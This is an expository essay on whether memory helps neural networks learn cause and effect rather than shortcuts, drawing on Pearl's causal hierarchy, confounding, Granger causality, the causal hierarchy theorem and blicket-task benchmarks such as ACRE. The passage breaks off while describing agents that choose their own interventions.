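# Does memory let neural networks learn cause and effect, and does it make them more reliable?

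## What cause, shortcut and memory mean for a trained model

A neural network is a computer model that learns from examples. Training adjusts its numerical weights until its outputs are close to those in the examples. The simplest networks compute each output from the current input alone. Many others have a memory, which is any store of earlier inputs, actions or outcomes that the model can use to produce its current output. Memory lets a language model follow a long conversation and a robot keep track of a ball that has rolled behind a box. It might also let a network learn what causes what, because a cause comes before its effect and is often missing from the current input. But a longer history also contains more coincidences, and a network can learn those too.

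Suppose a network learns to drive by imitating recordings of human drivers, and its input at every moment is the last ten seconds of video and pedal positions. In one recording, a pedestrian steps off the curb and the driver brakes. The network may learn that drivers brake because somebody is in the road, or it may learn only that a driver who was braking a moment ago is probably still braking, which is nearly always true but has nothing to do with pedestrians. Either rule predicts the recordings well. But a network that has learned only the second rule won't start braking for a pedestrian when it drives the car itself, because the rule just continues whatever the network was already doing.

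### What an intervention changes

Telling these two rules apart takes a definition of cause. Philosophers have offered many, and the useful one here ties causes to what happens when something changes them: X is a cause of Y if intervening on X changes the probability of Y. An intervention sets X from outside, whereas an observation only registers the value that X already has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the difference with a barometer. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings storms. Anyone who reads a low value should expect a storm, but nobody can bring on a storm by pushing the needle down with a finger. Write do(X = x) for the act of setting X to the value x, and let X be the reading and Y the storm. Then:

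P(Y | X = x) ≠ P(Y), but P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y)

Pushing a barometer's needle cuts the link from the air pressure to the reading and leaves every other link alone. In a causal model with one equation for each variable, an intervention on X replaces the equation for X with "X = x" and keeps the rest.

Acting on X does not isolate its effect if the action is also linked to the outcome in some other way. If an experimenter checks the air pressure and sets a barometer's needle to match, the needle will still go with storms, although it causes none. A doctor who hands out a useless pill may raise the patients' hopes, and those hopes may speed recovery. The actions in a driving network's memory have the same problem. Human drivers brake because of what they see, and what they see also affects what happens next, so their recorded actions do not count as interventions.

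Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, use nearly the same definition for medicine: a cause is something whose change alters an outcome. They leave open whether anyone could make that change. They also treat coming first in time as necessary for a cause but not sufficient. A barometer's needle, for example, drops before a storm arrives but does not cause it. The distinction matters for memory because memory supplies the order of events.

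*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three increasingly demanding levels. The first, seeing, covers what goes with what, such as how likely a disease is given a symptom, written P(y | x). The second, doing, covers what happens if one acts, such as whether my headache will go if I take aspirin, written P(y | do(x)). The third, imagining, covers what would have happened otherwise, such as whether my headache would have gone without the aspirin I took. This is written P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was in fact y′. For the driving network, the corresponding questions are whether drivers tend to brake when the car ahead shows its brake lights, whether this car will stop in time if it brakes now, and whether it would have stopped in time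 had it braked a second earlier.

In Pearl's account, answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. A shop's sales records do not by themselves show what doubling the price would do, because earlier price rises happened in other circumstances. Even an experiment does not settle the third kind of question, such as how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it, because nobody can observe the same patient both ways. How much observations can show about such questions depends on what else one can assume.

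*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) restates the three levels and matches them to kinds of machine learning. Ordinary training on a fixed body of data, which includes imitating recorded drivers, is at the level of seeing. Multi-armed bandits, programs that repeatedly choose among options and learn from the payoff of the option they chose, are at the level of doing. Pearl said in 2018 that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered, but that claim needs checking against newer systems.

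### Why two things go together

Two variables can correlate without one causing the other. Bashir and colleagues imagine a study in which people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease. Wealthier and better-educated people buy more bookshelves and also see the dentist more often; the bookshelves themselves don't affect their gums. Wealth and education together are a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other.

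A mediator, by contrast, lies on the path from a cause to its effect. Education improves people's knowledge of how to clean their teeth, and that knowledge reduces gum disease. The knowledge is the mediator, and education is still a cause.

A collider is a common effect of two variables. For example, bacteria on the teeth and a faulty immune response can each cause gum disease. Even if these two causes are unrelated in the general population, looking only at patients with gum disease creates a correlation between them, because a patient with very clean teeth most likely got the disease through a faulty immune response.

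Driving offers examples of confounders, mediators and colliders. Rain makes drivers switch on their wipers and brake earlier, so it confounds wipers and braking. The brake pedal is a mediator because a driver who sees a pedestrian presses it to slow the car. If a network already has the pedal position, information about the pedestrian adds little to its prediction of the car's speed. A collider can come from the memory itself. Suppose a system stores only near misses, which happen either when the driver is distracted or when a pedestrian steps out suddenly. In the stored cases, pedestrians will then seem more likely to step out suddenly when the driver is attentive.

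### Shortcuts and changed conditions

A spurious correlation is a statistical association between two variables that does not come from one causing the other. The wipers and the early braking are an example. A shortcut is a rule that relies on a spurious correlation, works on the training data, and fails when the correlation changes.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to tell them apart by position and ignored what they looked like.

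A network could have solved the original task by at least three rules: judging shape, judging position, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test that kept the original arrangement could have shown which rule it used. A high score on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data, is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned a cause. An informative test includes a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which people use it.

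Such shifts also happen without an experimenter creating them. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. They think more data won't necessarily fix this, because large datasets also contain systematic biases.

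A rule can be useful without following a cause. Yellow fingertips predict gum disease, as Bashir and colleagues point out, because smokers have both. A dentist could rely on that for years, but the prediction would fail if smokers switched to a cigarette that left no stain, and cleaning the fingers would not improve the gums. Whether a non-causal rule does harm therefore depends on whether conditions change and whether anyone uses it to decide how to intervene.

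A network's design also affects which shortcuts it can learn. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in an image, so it could not have learned the position shortcut with the stars and moons. Adding a memory can make new shortcuts available, because it gives the network more inputs. Some of these may be causes the network previously lacked, while others merely correlate with the outcome.

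### How networks write and read the past

*Memory in Deep Time-Series Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory through the operations of writing new information to a store, reading from it, and combining what was read with the current input to produce the output. The paper does not count weights that stay fixed after training as memory, because they hold general regularities from the training data rather than particular past events that the model could look up.

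Recurrent networks hold their memory in a state, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step from the new input and the old state. In early versions the influence of an input tended to fade away or blow up over many steps. The Long Short-Term Memory network, or LSTM, dates from 1997 and eases the problem with gates. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, reduce the idea to one line:

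x(t+1) = x(t) + g(context) · i(t)

Here x is the stored value, i is the input and g is a gate that the network sets according to context. The stored value stays the same for as long as the gate is at zero, and new input enters when the gate is open. The network doesn't need a lookup to read its memory, since the whole state feeds into the next computation. However, the state has a fixed size, so the network has to compress its history and may discard a detail that matters later.

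Other designs keep separate entries and look them up. Each entry i has a key kᵢ, which serves as its label, and a value vᵢ, which holds its content. The network produces a query q, and the read works as follows:

wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ),  r = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

The product q·kᵢ is large when query and key point the same way, so it measures their similarity. The exponentials and the division, together called a softmax, turn these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The result r is the weighted sum of the values. If three entries score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so r consists mostly of the best match's value. Because a small change in any key or query changes r only a little, ordinary training can adjust the whole mechanism.

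End-to-end memory networks apply this rule to short texts. In the version described in *MEMO* (Banino, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2020), the network turns each stored sentence into a key and a value, and the question into a query. It then reads the memory several times, using each result to help form the next query, so that one fact can lead to another. Banino and colleagues were skeptical of the usual evidence that such networks reason, because some tasks in bAbI, a popular collection of question-and-answer tasks, repeat material between training and test, which a network can exploit. On a new task that required linking facts that never appeared together, existing designs struggled with longer chains of facts.

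The neural Turing machine of Graves and colleagues can also rewrite its memory while it works. The memory is a table of numbers in which each row serves as both key and value. To write, the network assigns each row a weight, then erases old content and adds new content in proportion to that weight. It can find a row by similarity or move from one row to its neighbor. Its 2016 successor, the differentiable neural computer, also records the order in which it wrote its entries, so it can retrace a sequence of events.

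Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, read from memory with the same formula, apart from a scaling factor, in an operation called attention. Their memory is the context window, the stretch of text or other input that the model can process at once. Every position in the window supplies a key and a value, and writing to this memory means appending more input. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, notes that models recall information from the middle of a long window less reliably than information near either end. Many transformers use a "causal attention mask", which sets the weights of all later positions to zero so that the model cannot use later input. "Causal" here refers to order in time, and the mask has no bearing on whether the model represents causes.

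Language-model agents are programs that let a language model act over many steps by running code or searching the web. They often keep notes that outlast the context window. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent stores each past request as a key and its solution as a value. When a new request arrives, an embedding model converts it into a vector. The system compares this vector with the stored keys and puts the few closest entries into the context window with the request. Some systems also weigh how recent and how important a note is, according to the survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026).

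These lookup rules measure similarity, sometimes with recency or importance added, and none of them tests for causation. A network can still learn causes, because training shapes the keys and queries in a memory network or a transformer, and "similar" can come to mean whatever helps the prediction. The query computed when a car is about to brake may end up matching a pedestrian's first step off the curb. But training rewards the prediction, and the copied brake signal may serve that just as well. Retrieval from an agent's notes is less able to adapt if the embedding model stays fixed. Du gives the example of a user who asks why a program crashed. The agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago, but the most similar sentence in the store may be something else.

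*Jev-Mem* (2026) adds a hand-designed causal check to an agent's memory. The check scores whether an earlier event caused, enabled or explains a newer one. Under its instructions, similarity or chronology alone is not enough. A score of at least 0.60 creates a causal link between the two notes. The check judges causes from written accounts of what happened, without intervening on anything.

Most experiments on whether memory helps use simple cause and effect, with one or a few causes, an effect the learner can observe, and a short delay between them. Examples are a switch turning on a lamp and a pedestrian making a driver brake. Smoking causing gum disease is a harder case, because many causes contribute and the damage takes years to show. Success on the simple cases would be weak evidence about the hard ones, but failure would be more informative, because the cause is recent enough to still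 be in memory and there are few other possible causes.

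## What a record of the past can and cannot show about causes

The hope that memory teaches a network about causes rests on a short argument:

1. Causes come before their effects.
2. A memory holds what came before.
3. A network that predicts an event well from what came before must have found the event's causes.
4. So a network that has a memory and learns to predict well learns causes.

Premise 1 is reasonable, and methods for finding causes in time series generally assume it. Premise 2 needs a qualification, because a memory holds only what some sensor or writer put into it. Premise 3 fails because a network can make the best possible predictions and still have the causes wrong, as an example with a lamp and a bell shows.

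### A lamp, a bell and a hidden timer

Once a minute, a lamp either flashes or stays dark with equal probability, regardless of what it did before. A moment later a bell may ring, with probability 0.9 after a flash and 0.1 otherwise. Two different devices could behave this way.

In world 1, a wire runs from the lamp to the bell, and a flash makes the bell ring, with some misfires. World 2 has no such wire. A timer inside the casing is on in half of the minutes, at random. When the timer is on, it flashes the lamp and then rings the bell with probability 0.9. When it is off, the lamp stays dark and the bell rings with probability 0.1.

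| | World 1: lamp causes bell | World 2: timer drives both |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, bell | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Flash, no bell | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| No flash, bell | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| No flash, no bell | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Bell after do(lamp on) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Bell after do(lamp off) | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Someone who only watches the lamp and the bell sees the first four rows, which are the same in both worlds. Each minute is independent of the others, so every sequence of minutes, however long, has the same probability in both worlds. A network with a perfect memory of a million minutes would receive the same kind of input in either world and learn the same rule. Its best rule, "expect the bell after a flash", is right 90% of the time in both.

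The worlds give different results when somebody switches the lamp on by hand. In world 1 the bell then rings with probability 0.9. In world 2 this doesn't affect the timer, which is still on half the time, so the bell rings with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Switching the lamp off gives the same probability. So the lamp in world 2 has no effect on the bell, even though it predicts the bell very well.

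The record does narrow things down. In half of the minutes the lamp would have flashed anyway, and for those minutes the record shows what follows a flash: a bell with probability 0.9. In the other half the lamp stayed dark, and the record contains nothing about what a forced flash would have done. Call that unknown probability q. Then:

P(bell | do(lamp on)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × q

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the answer lies between 0.45 and 0.95. World 1 has q = 0.9 and world 2 has q = 0.1. More minutes of memory make the estimate of the 0.9 in the first term more precise, but they don't narrow the range of possible values for q.

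### What a recorded timer adds

Now let the memory record the timer as well, and let the connection between timer and lamp in world 2 be loose, so that the lamp matches the timer only 80% of the time. A thousand typical minutes would look like this:

| Timer | Lamp | Minutes | Bells |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Flash | 400 | 360 |
| On | Dark | 100 | 90 |
| Off | Flash | 100 | 10 |
| Off | Dark | 400 | 40 |

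Without the timer column, the lamp still looks like a cause. The bell rings in 370 of the 500 minutes with a flash (74%) and in 130 of the 500 without one (26%). This difference disappears when the timer column is included. The bell rings in 90% of the minutes when the timer is on and 10% of the minutes when it is off, whether or not the lamp flashes.

The back-door formula turns this comparison into an estimate of what an intervention would do. (The name comes from causal diagrams, in which a confounder opens a second path between two variables, by the back door.) With X for the lamp, Y for the bell and z for the state of the timer:

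P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z)

The formula gives a bell rate of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 whether the lamp is switched on or off. The raw rate of 0.74 combines the same two bell rates with different weights, 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, because the timer is on in 80% of the minutes with a flash. If someone switched the lamp by hand, the timer would be on only half the time, so the correct weights are the 0.5 and 0.5 that the formula uses.

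Memory helps here. A network that learns to predict the bell from both columns will ignore the lamp, because the lamp adds no information once the timer is known. In this case, learning to predict well also means learning the correct causes, as follows from premise 3.

But they coincide only because the lamp and the timer sometimes disagree. If they always agree, the two middle rows of the table are empty. The formula uses how often the bell rings when the lamp flashes and the timer is off, and there are no such minutes to count. A network could then rely on the lamp, the timer or any mixture of the two and predict equally well. Near-perfect agreement is almost as bad in practice. If the lamp matches the timer 99% of the time, a thousand minutes will contain about five flashes with the timer off, and the estimate for a forced flash depends on those five.

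The formula also depends on knowing what the extra column is. Suppose the timer is replaced with a relay that the lamp sets correctly 80% of the time, and the relay then rings the bell. The four rows of counts stay the same, but the lamp is now a cause, and do(lamp on) gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Someone who adjusted for the relay would get 0.5 and wrongly conclude that the lamp has no effect. If the memory shows that the extra device changes state before the lamp flashes, the lamp can't have set it. Time order can therefore rule out one direction of influence, but it can't rule out an unrecorded common cause.

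### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that almost every case is like the lamp and the bell. Their theorem concerns structural causal models, which have one equation per variable, a set of background variables from outside the model, and a probability distribution over those background variables. A complete model of this kind determines the answer to every question at all three of Pearl's levels.

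The theorem limits how much of the true model one can recover from lower-level information. If every model that matched the true model's observational probabilities also matched it on every intervention, the second level would "collapse" to the first, and observation would be enough. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) formally states that the set of models for which a higher level collapses to a lower one has measure zero. Exceptions may exist, but a model drawn at random has zero probability of being one, just as a dart has zero probability of landing on one exact point. More computing power does not remove the limit, and Bareinboim and colleagues point out that no amount of data does either. *Neural Causal Abstractions* also extends the limit to coarser descriptions of a system, so a network cannot avoid it by summarizing its history in a few high-level features.

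A large enough neural network can approximate any function, but that is not enough for it to learn cause and effect from observations alone. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) defined a neural causal model, which is a structural causal model whose equations are neural networks and whose background variables are random numbers between 0 and 1. They showed that for any structural causal model of the kind they consider, some neural causal model matches it at all three levels. A network that has the lamp and the bell right therefore exists, but training on observations gives no reason to arrive at it, because other networks fit the observations equally well and give different answers about interventions. The exceptions again have measure zero.

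Xia and colleagues assume that each variable takes finitely many values and that no variable causes itself through a loop. The second assumption restricts little when studying memory, because readings taken at different times count as separate variables. If the bell at noon affects the lamp at 12:01, the lamp's readings at noon and at 12:01 are two variables, so there is no loop.

The theorem shows that the observational level almost never determines the whole of the level above it for a learner that has only the record. A record can still answer some causal questions. The lamp's record, for instance, rules out 0.2 as the effect of a forced flash. According to Bareinboim (2025), a causal answer requires a question, some data, and a model that encodes assumptions. A longer memory adds to the data but doesn't supply the question or the model.

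### What breaks the tie

A learner can tell world 1 from world 2 by using recorded confounders, recorded interventions, or built-in assumptions. The timer column was a recorded confounder, and it worked only because the lamp sometimes didn't follow the timer and the learner knew the timer was a common cause.

Recorded interventions give more direct evidence. Suppose somebody tosses a coin each minute for 200 minutes and sets the lamp accordingly. Of the hundred or so minutes with the lamp on, the bell will ring during about 90 in world 1 and about 50 in world 2. The coin has no connection to the timer, so this works even if nobody knows the timer exists. But the memory has to record in which minutes the coin set the lamp. If it mixes them unmarked with an equal number of ordinary minutes, the bell rate in world 2 is 0.7 after a flash and 0.3 otherwise, and the lamp looks like a weak cause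 of the bell, although it has no effect. Experiments are needed to show whether networks learn from remembered trials.

Assumptions can replace experiments altogether. The short note *3 layer causal hierarchy* describes two ways to find the probability of an outcome under an intervention. One can estimate it from a randomized trial or calculate it from a causal network, which is a diagram of what affects what, with the associated probabilities. Xia and colleagues build the diagram into the neural model, where it determines which variables feed into each equation and which equations share a hidden input. If the diagram has no hidden common causes and every combination of values has some chance of occurring, every effect can be computed from observations.

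For harder cases, their procedure trains two neural causal models that respect the same diagram and fit the records. One makes the effect in question as large as possible, and the other makes it as small as possible. If both give the same number, the diagram and the data determine the effect. For the lamp and the bell, with a diagram that allows both a wire and a hidden common cause, the models would give 0.95 and 0.45, and the procedure would report failure. With a diagram that forbids the hidden cause, both would give 0.9. That is correct in world 1 but wrong in world 2, and no one could detect the mistake from the record.

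A defender of memory should argue that the right architecture may supply the missing assumptions, since a network's architecture and training always favor some rules over others. Some designers of recurrent networks say theirs does. The theorem doesn't refute this, but it means the claim needs support from outside the training record.

### Granger causality

The best case for getting causes from prediction is older than any of these networks. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, proposed a definition that economists still use. Let U be all the information in the universe up to the previous moment, and let σ²(X | U) be the variance of the error that the best predictor of X makes when it uses U. Then Y causes X if

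σ²(X | U) < σ²(X | U − Y)

Under this definition, Y causes X if leaving out the history of Y makes the best possible prediction of X worse. This is a much stricter test than correlation. A barometer's needle, for instance, does not count as a cause of the weather, because its history adds nothing to the prediction once the record includes the air pressure itself.

Granger called the definition's reliance on all available information its "completely unreal aspect". In practice, researchers use a limited set of series, so "causes" means "causes relative to this set". He recognized that if a third series drives both X and Y but is missing from the set, the test may find a spurious cause.

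A hidden common cause is more misleading when it affects one variable before the other, because the earlier effect can look like the cause of the later one. *Estimating Granger Causality with Unobserved Confounders via Deep Latent-Variable Recurrent Neural Network* (2019) describes a hidden variable that affects x after two steps and y after four. If the timer is the hidden variable, the lamp is x and the bell is y, then the lamp flashes two steps before the bell rings. The lamp's history helps predict the bell, but the bell's history doesn't help predict the lamp, so by Granger's test the lamp causes the bell.

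*Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* (2022) shows that, under certain assumptions, a hidden common cause can imitate one-way influence only if it reaches the supposed cause before the supposed effect. The paper therefore suggests discarding pairs of series that seem to influence each other in both directions, although this also discards some real causes. This is a sensible precaution, but it would not rule out the timer, which reaches the supposed cause first.

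A fuller record does not always help either. Granger considers two series that grow in a straight line, X = bt and Y = c(t + 1). One can predict X perfectly from either its own last value or the last value of Y, and he concedes that there is no way to decide whether Y is a cause, just as with the lamp and timer that always agree. He also shows that recording too rarely can mislead. If Y affects X after one step and the data include only every second step, the influence can look instantaneous. A robot that stores only every tenth video frame has the same problem with anything that happens between stored frames.

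### The same idea with transformers

The most ambitious recent version of the argument comes from Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*. They train a transformer to forecast many time series at once and then ask how sensitive each forecast is to each past value. Their theorem says that variable j has a direct effect on variable i after a delay of ℓ steps exactly when

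E[(∂ log p(X_i,t | past) / ∂x_j,t−ℓ)²] > 0

The expression measures whether a small change to one past value changes the predicted distribution, on average over the data. If it does, that value is a cause, so premise 3 seems to follow as a theorem.

It has, given four assumptions. Every effect takes at least one step. The window of history is long enough to include every direct cause. No two influences cancel each other out completely in the data. And any hidden variables create no dependence between a variable and something that isn't its cause. The last assumption excludes world 2, because the hidden timer creates exactly that kind of dependence. The theorem is also less specific to transformers than the title suggests, since Wang and colleagues note that it applies to any model that fits the conditional distribution.

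Their experiments support this. On simulated data with known causes, the transformer generally matched or beat older methods, and it improved with more data. Its advantage was clearest where relations were nonlinear, delays were long or the rules changed over time. In deep transformers, the sensitivities worked for identifying causes, but the attention weights revealed little about them. As the researchers added hidden variables, the transformer picked up more spurious links. They could correct much of this error by passing its links to a separate algorithm that allows for hidden causes. Memory and a good forecaster can therefore reveal a lot about causes when everything relevant is on record, but accurate forecasts don't show whether it is.

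*Amortized Causal Discovery* (2020) offers a partial way around this. It trains one network on many systems with different causal structures, so the network can use what it learns from some systems to infer the structure of others. In experiments, this reduced the harm from hidden confounders, although according to the paper, the method may not identify them and its predicted links may still differ from the true ones. The approach presumably helps only while new systems resemble those in training, so it also relies on an assumption, though one the network learned from data.

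A more modest aim is to detect that something is missing from the record. Adedayo (2026), in *Conditioning-Depth Diagnostics for Hidden Memory in Temporal Causal Discovery*, reruns a Granger-style method with more and more history and checks whether the inferred causal links change. If the recorded variables capture the state of the system, extra history should make no systematic difference. If a hidden process persists over time, older observations contain information about it, and including them may remove links that looked direct. In simulations with ten variables and 2,000 time steps, the links stayed the same in all ten runs without a hidden driver. With a persistent hidden driver, they changed in all ten runs under one variant of the method and in eight of ten under a stricter one.

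The results were less clear in real data. In recordings of neurons from four zebrafish larvae, including one extra step of history removed between 13 and 25 more links than it added. Yet the changes were no larger than chance would produce in a simple model without hidden memory, and that model fitted the recordings imperfectly. Even a clear warning from this check would not identify the problem, because a missing variable, a longer delay, a measurement error or a change in the system can all trigger it. The check would also miss the timer in the lamp and bell example, because the timer starts afresh every minute and leaves no trace in older observations, so extra history changes nothing.

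### Memories built for prediction

Most memory systems are not designed to separate causes from other predictors. In their September 2026 survey of memory in time-series models, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that existing mechanisms mostly serve to make predictions more accurate. Such a memory may capture which events tend to recur together without preserving the mechanism that connects them. This is a judgment about a large literature, and Nguyen and colleagues list the issue among the open problems.

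In one of the survey's examples, Nguyen and colleagues gave Chronos, a general forecasting model, increasing amounts of history and had it forecast a winter peak in electricity demand. With less than about 90 days of history, adding more made little difference. The error fell sharply once the window reached back to the previous winter's peak, about 275 to 300 days earlier. The longer history improved the prediction even though last winter's peak did not cause this winter's. Cold weather presumably contributed to both, and an operator who had somehow flattened demand last January would still need the power stations this year.

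Retrieval by similarity has a related weakness. Two days can have nearly identical demand curves until noon and then diverge because one is an ordinary summer day and the other is the start of a heatwave that isn't in the record. A system that looks up the closest match can retrieve the wrong day without any indication of error. The survey reports that on data with many variables, retrieval can make forecasts worse when similar pasts do not lead to similar futures.

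Nguyen and colleagues would like a memory that also keeps delayed effects, the conditions under which a mechanism holds, and the outcomes of interventions. Their example is a machine whose temperature rises after its load increases. A predictive memory needs to store only that the rise in temperature follows the increase in load. To work out what would happen if an operator cut the load, the system would have to retain how load, temperature and the state of the machine depend on each other. The most useful entries for learning that would be records of times when someone actually cut the load.

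## Working out which object is the cause from remembered trials

Records of interventions should be enough to identify simple causes, because intervening removes the ambiguity that remains when someone only watches the lamp and the bell. Psychologists use the blicket task, which Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000, to test whether children can identify causes this way. In the task, a machine lights up when certain objects, given the made-up name "blickets", are on it. The child sees which objects go on the machine and whether it lights up, and then has to say which ones are blickets. An object is on the machine only because somebody put it there, so every trial is an intervention.

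The task also needs memory, since no single trial settles the status of every object. Suppose that one blicket is always enough to light the machine, that nothing else lights it, and that six trials go like this:

| Trial | Objects on the machine | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Lit |
| 2 | B | Dark |
| 3 | A and B | Lit |
| 4 | C and D | Lit |
| 5 | D | Dark |
| 6 | C and E | Lit |

A is a blicket, since it lit the machine by itself. The evidence for C is indirect, because C was never on the machine alone. C and D together lit it and D alone did not, so C must be a blicket. B is not a blicket, because it did nothing by itself in trial 2, and A explains why the machine lit in trial 3 with B on it. Psychologists call this screening off. E is an example of backward blocking. The machine lit the only time E was on it, but C was there too and would have lit it anyway, so the right answer is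 that these trials don't settle whether E is a blicket.

The machine was lit in every trial with A, C or E, in half of the trials with B, and in half of those with D. A learner that relies only on these co-occurrence rates will be as sure of E as of A, and will give B and D an even chance of being blickets, although trials 2 and 5 rule them out. Checking every possible set of blickets against all six trials does better. Five objects allow 32 sets, and only two fit: A and C, or A, C and E.

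### Pictures of trials

*ACRE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) turned the task into a test for networks that process images. Each of its 30,000 problems has six computer-generated pictures of trials, in which objects of various shapes, colors and materials sit on a machine that is either lit or dark. The first three pictures show a blicket alone, another object alone and then both together. The next three show new objects in trickier combinations. The network then has to answer "lit", "dark" or "undetermined" for each of four more pictures, so random guessing gets a third of the answers right. Two of these pictures show a single object, and the other two add objects to a trial in which the machine stayed dark.

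The problems are divided into three splits of equal size. In one, the training and test problems are of the same kind. The compositional split uses different combinations of shape, material and color in training and testing. For example, training might include red metal cubes and blue rubber spheres, while red rubber cubes appear only in the test. In the systematic split, the machine is lit in three of the six trials during training and in four during testing. The rule that one blicket lights the machine never changes.

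Zhang and colleagues tested seven neural networks. One, CNN-LSTM, converted each picture into numbers and passed these to an LSTM one picture at a time. Another, CNN-BERT, passed them to a transformer. On problems of the same kind as in training, the best network answered 44% of the questions correctly, and none got all four questions right on more than 4% of problems. Every network had the complete record of trials in its input, so a lack of memory can't explain the low scores.

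The researchers also built hybrid systems, in which a network identifies the objects and a hand-designed algorithm does the reasoning. One hybrid, NS-RW, counted how often each object appeared on a lit machine. The best, NS-Opt, fitted a structural causal model to the six trials and answered 66% of the questions correctly, but it seldom detected when a question had no definite answer.

### Attention over objects

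Ding, Hill and colleagues (2020) did much better with a network named Aloe, which they describe in *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (a later revision of the paper covers ACRE). First, a component named MONet divides each picture into objects and summarizes each object as a vector, without needing object labels. A transformer then receives the vectors from all the pictures at once, so attention can compare an object in one trial directly with an object in another. In the example above, attention could link D in trial 4 to D in trial 5, which is the comparison that identifies C. One extra vector collects information from all the others, and a small network converts it into an answer. During training, Aloe also has to fill in object vectors that the researchers have blanked out.

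The scores on the systematic split, in percent, show how much the systems differ by type of inference:

| System | Direct | Indirect | Screening off | Backward blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NS-RW (counting) | 92.4 | 99.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| CNN-LSTM | 42.6 | 37.6 | 63.3 | 8.7 |
| CNN-BERT | 56.0 | 68.3 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| NS-Opt | 94.7 | 88.4 | 82.8 | 16.1 |
| Aloe | 97.2 | 71.2 | 99.0 | 94.5 |

Counting is nearly perfect on direct and indirect evidence and useless on the rest, so only the last two columns can show that a system does more than count. A high score in just one of them means little, because the answer to a backward-blocking question is always "undetermined", and a network that gives this answer too often will do well on those questions and badly on the others. This may explain CNN-BERT's results, but it can't explain Aloe's, which were good in both columns. Aloe answered 94% of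 all questions correctly on the systematic split and 92% on the compositional one, where its score for backward blocking was lower, at 79%. Oddly, its weakest result on the systematic split was on indirect evidence, where counting would have been enough.

Ding and colleagues credit the combination of attention and object vectors for Aloe's performance, because CNN-BERT uses attention without objects and NS-Opt uses objects without attention. But those systems differ from Aloe in many other ways. Removing one part of Aloe at a time would give better evidence, although the researchers report such tests only for questions about videos.

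### What Aloe may have learned

Ding and colleagues describe Aloe's success at backward blocking as "dispelling the notion that neural networks can only find correlation". It refutes the narrower view that networks can only count what occurs together within a problem. The larger claim depends on what Aloe learned in training, where it had a great deal of help that children in the original experiments did not. Each ACRE split has 6,000 training problems with four questions each, which gives 24,000 worked answers, many of them "undetermined".

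Besides, a short procedure solves every ACRE problem:

1. Cross out every object that was on the machine in a dark trial.
2. For each lit trial, list the objects that remain. At least one object on each list must be a blicket.
3. Given a new set of objects, answer "dark" if all of them are crossed out, "lit" if the set includes everything on at least one list, and "undetermined" otherwise.

In the example, step 1 crosses out B and D. This leaves four lists: A, A, C, and C with E. No list contains only E, so the answer for E is "undetermined". Aloe's scores don't show whether it learned a procedure like this, but such a procedure would be enough to produce them.

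In one sense this procedure is clearly causal inference, because it correctly predicts the results of interventions that aren't in the record. But it works only for machines that never misfire and that light up whenever even one blicket is present. Suppose a different machine needs two blickets, and A and B light it together but not separately. The procedure rules out both objects, which leaves no possible cause for the trial in which the machine lit up. ACRE's splits change the look of the objects and the number of lit trials but keep the same rule, so they don't test Aloe on such a machine. Ding and colleagues also caution that hidden biases may keep their test sets from measuring the intended abilities.

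Aloe's result is also compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the pictures record interventions and the training answers show how to interpret them. Aloe learned a statistical relation between records of trials and correct answers, and within this family of puzzles that relation happens to be a method for finding causes.

### Agents that choose their own trials

In ACRE, the model is given its trials, whereas Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that pick their own. Each episode has five variables and a new causal graph that determines which ones affect which. One variable is always hidden, so it can act as an unseen common cause. The agent spends four steps gathering information and then takes a quiz. In the interventional version, it sets one visible variable to 5 at each of the four steps and sees the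 values of the other visible ones. For the quiz, the program sets a visible variable to −5 and tells the agent which one. The agent must pick the variable that will now have the highest value, and its reward is the value of the variable it picks.

Suppose the agent sets P to 5 and Q drops to about −5. If the quiz sets P to −5, Q should rise to about 5, so Q is a good choice. An agent that no longer has its trial with P in memory can't predict this.

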